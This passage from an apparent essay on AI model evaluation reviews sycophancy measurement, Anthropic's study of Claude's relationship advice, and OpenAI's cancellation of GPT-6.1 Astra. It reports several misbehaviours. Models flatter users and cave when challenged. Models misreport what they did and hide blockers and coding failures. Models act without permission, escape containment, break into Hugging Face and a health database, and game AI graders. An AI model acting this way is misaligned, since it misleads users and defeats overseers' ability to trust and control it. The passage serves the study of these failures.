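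Counting words needs no grader, so a developer could compare 100,000 answers from each version. In this example, that would give about 10 uses of "goblin" from the old version and 27 or 28 from the new one, which is enough to notice. But nobody knows beforehand which word to count. If a developer compared 50,000 different words, more than a thousand would have risen by two standard errors through chance alone, and many others would have risen for good reasons, such as names in the news, so someone would have to read the list. Word counts would also have exposed HH's "amazing" and "game-changer", but they would not expose a model that endorses bad decisions in plain language.

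The comparison of reward signals may be the more useful part of the investigation, because a developer can run it on a new signal before training anything. OpenAI could have taken pairs of answers to the same request, one flattering and one frank, and checked which the thumbs signal scored higher. Someone would still have to think of testing for flattery, but the comparison shows what training would encourage and costs much less than training a model to find out. OpenAI says its researchers gained new tools for auditing model behaviour from the goblin investigation.

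### Claude's advice about relationships

Anthropic also found its clearest evidence of sycophancy in released models. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and narrowed them to about 639,000, each with a different user. A classifier found that in 37,657 of those, roughly 6 percent, someone asked what to do in their own life.

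A second classifier judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, based on whether it was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. These criteria describe social sycophancy much better than a test with an answer key does. For example, agreeing that the user's partner was "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only the user's account counted as a failure.

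Claude's rate of sycophancy was highest in conversations about spirituality, but Anthropic concentrated on relationships because they come up more often. Claude was sycophantic in 25 percent of conversations about relationships, compared with 9 percent of all guidance conversations. Relationships made up 12 percent of the guidance conversations and therefore about a third of the sycophantic ones.

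As a possible reason, the study reports that people challenged Claude's answers in 21 percent of conversations about relationships, compared with 15 percent on average in other subjects. Across all subjects, Claude was sycophantic 18 percent of the time when people challenged it and 9 percent when they did not. A test that grades one reply to one message would miss this, because the user has no chance to object.

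Anthropic collected ways people pushed back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and wrote artificial conversations based on them. During training, Claude gave two answers to each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's constitution, its counterpart to OpenAI's Model Spec.

To check the result, Anthropic used real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. It gave the new model part of each conversation as though the new model had written the earlier replies. Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so these replies make it harder for the new model to avoid sycophancy. In this test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved in other subjects too.

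The feedback button collects the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had used as a reward in training HH. Here the ratings only supplied conversations to test and did not determine whether an answer was good.

Anthropic cautioned that it could not say how much of the improvement the new data had caused, because many things change between two generations of a model and it did not train a version without that data for comparison. Its graders were Claude models, and people checked only a small subset of their verdicts. As with OpenAI's October tests, selecting conversations in which older models had failed favours the newer one to some degree. Anthropic did not say in the post whether it would have held back Opus 4.7 if the rate had not fallen.

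### The model that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) first reported the decision in the Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

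OpenAI compared a new version with the old one on specific behaviours, found the new one worse, and stopped the launch even though it was better at long tasks and writing. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's verdict in its title. This is close to what a behavioural regression test is for. In April 2025, OpenAI had let good results elsewhere outweigh a complaint about behaviour.

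OpenAI was under other pressure that month besides the test results. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, notes that since July two OpenAI models had escaped containment and broken into the developer platform Hugging Face, while another had got into Australia's health system database. The week before the cancellation, OpenAI had said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks with external tools. These events gave it strong reasons to be cautious about a model that exceeds its instructions. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have cancelled the same model a year earlier.

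OpenAI had written at least one of its tests in response to the Hugging Face incident. Tests are usually written this way, after a fault has already caused harm. This one gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its deployment safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI has not said whether this was one of the tests on which GPT-6.1 Astra fell short.

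Seven weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol with a related fault. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) cites a report from The New Stack that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures, but does not say what it was compared with.

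So a regression in honesty about its own work helped to stop one model in September but not another in November. There may be a good explanation for the difference. GPT-6.1 Astra also exceeded its instructions, whereas GPT-6.2 apparently did so less than GPT-6 Astra, and a missing file is less serious than an unauthorised action. The instructions in Codex may also have reduced the rate to an acceptable level, although developers who use the model elsewhere don't necessarily get them. But OpenAI has not published the limits it applied to either model, so outsiders can't tell whether it followed a consistent rule or made a decision that depended on the circumstances.

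### What system cards report now

OpenAI's recent system cards cover how models behave as agents much more than how they talk to people. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on obeying restrictions, respecting warnings, deception in coding, a broken search tool and behaviour in realistic workplaces. It also covers whether the model games its evaluations, and includes tests by AISI and the research group Apollo Research. Sycophancy had its own section in the GPT-5 card, but it does not appear in any of the new card's headings for safety, health, hallucination or alignment.

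OpenAI may still run the sycophancy test and report the results under another heading or use them only internally. It may also have stopped publishing them because the scores no longer varied much, the reason it gave in August 2025 for planning to retire an older set of tests for forbidden content. But sycophancy scores are most useful as a series, because seeing a slow decline over several versions requires all the scores.

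The tests in the GPT-6 Astra card that come closest to measuring sycophancy are about mental health. They include "dynamic" benchmarks, in which a simulated user responds to the model and tries to draw out a bad answer. Such tests can reveal a gradual slide into agreement, like the one Anthropic found when people pushed back. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an October update, keeps these tests and adds a section called MentalHealthBench. It also has a section on "blocker deception", as does OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Publishing a card for an update is a change from April 2025, when OpenAI described an update to GPT-4o in three sentences in the release notes.

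Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-5.6*, an analysis of the system card for OpenAI's earlier model, that Anthropic's cards contain many things that OpenAI's leave out. Anthropic said in its guidance study that it had begun to monitor in its system cards whether Claude's advice is honest and preserves the user's autonomy, and that it planned further evaluations for high-stakes questions about law, parenting, health and money.

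Google's record since the Gemini episode is harder for outsiders to judge, because no published results show what its new evaluation sets for pictures of people have caught.

OpenAI has also moved some of its checks earlier. In September 2026, it said that models like GPT-6 Astra now have to pass a "blocking alignment evaluation" before its own staff can use them, citing the risk of harmful actions in cyberspace. According to The Next Web (2026), the same concern had delayed GPT-6 Astra's release earlier that year, though OpenAI was then worried about the model's ability, not a change in its behaviour.

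None of this has settled the older problem of whether people like talking to the models. Mowshowitz (2026) found in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that most reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra were negative. Users thought it was extremely intelligent but bad at working out what they wanted, and Mowshowitz suspected that it was very good at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly. These impressions were collected online and have the same bias towards complaint as the posts about HH. But Sam Altman had said much the same when he announced the model, and conceded that OpenAI had "more work ahead" to make its models nice to work with. OpenAI therefore knew about this fault before the public did and decided not to delay the release because of it.
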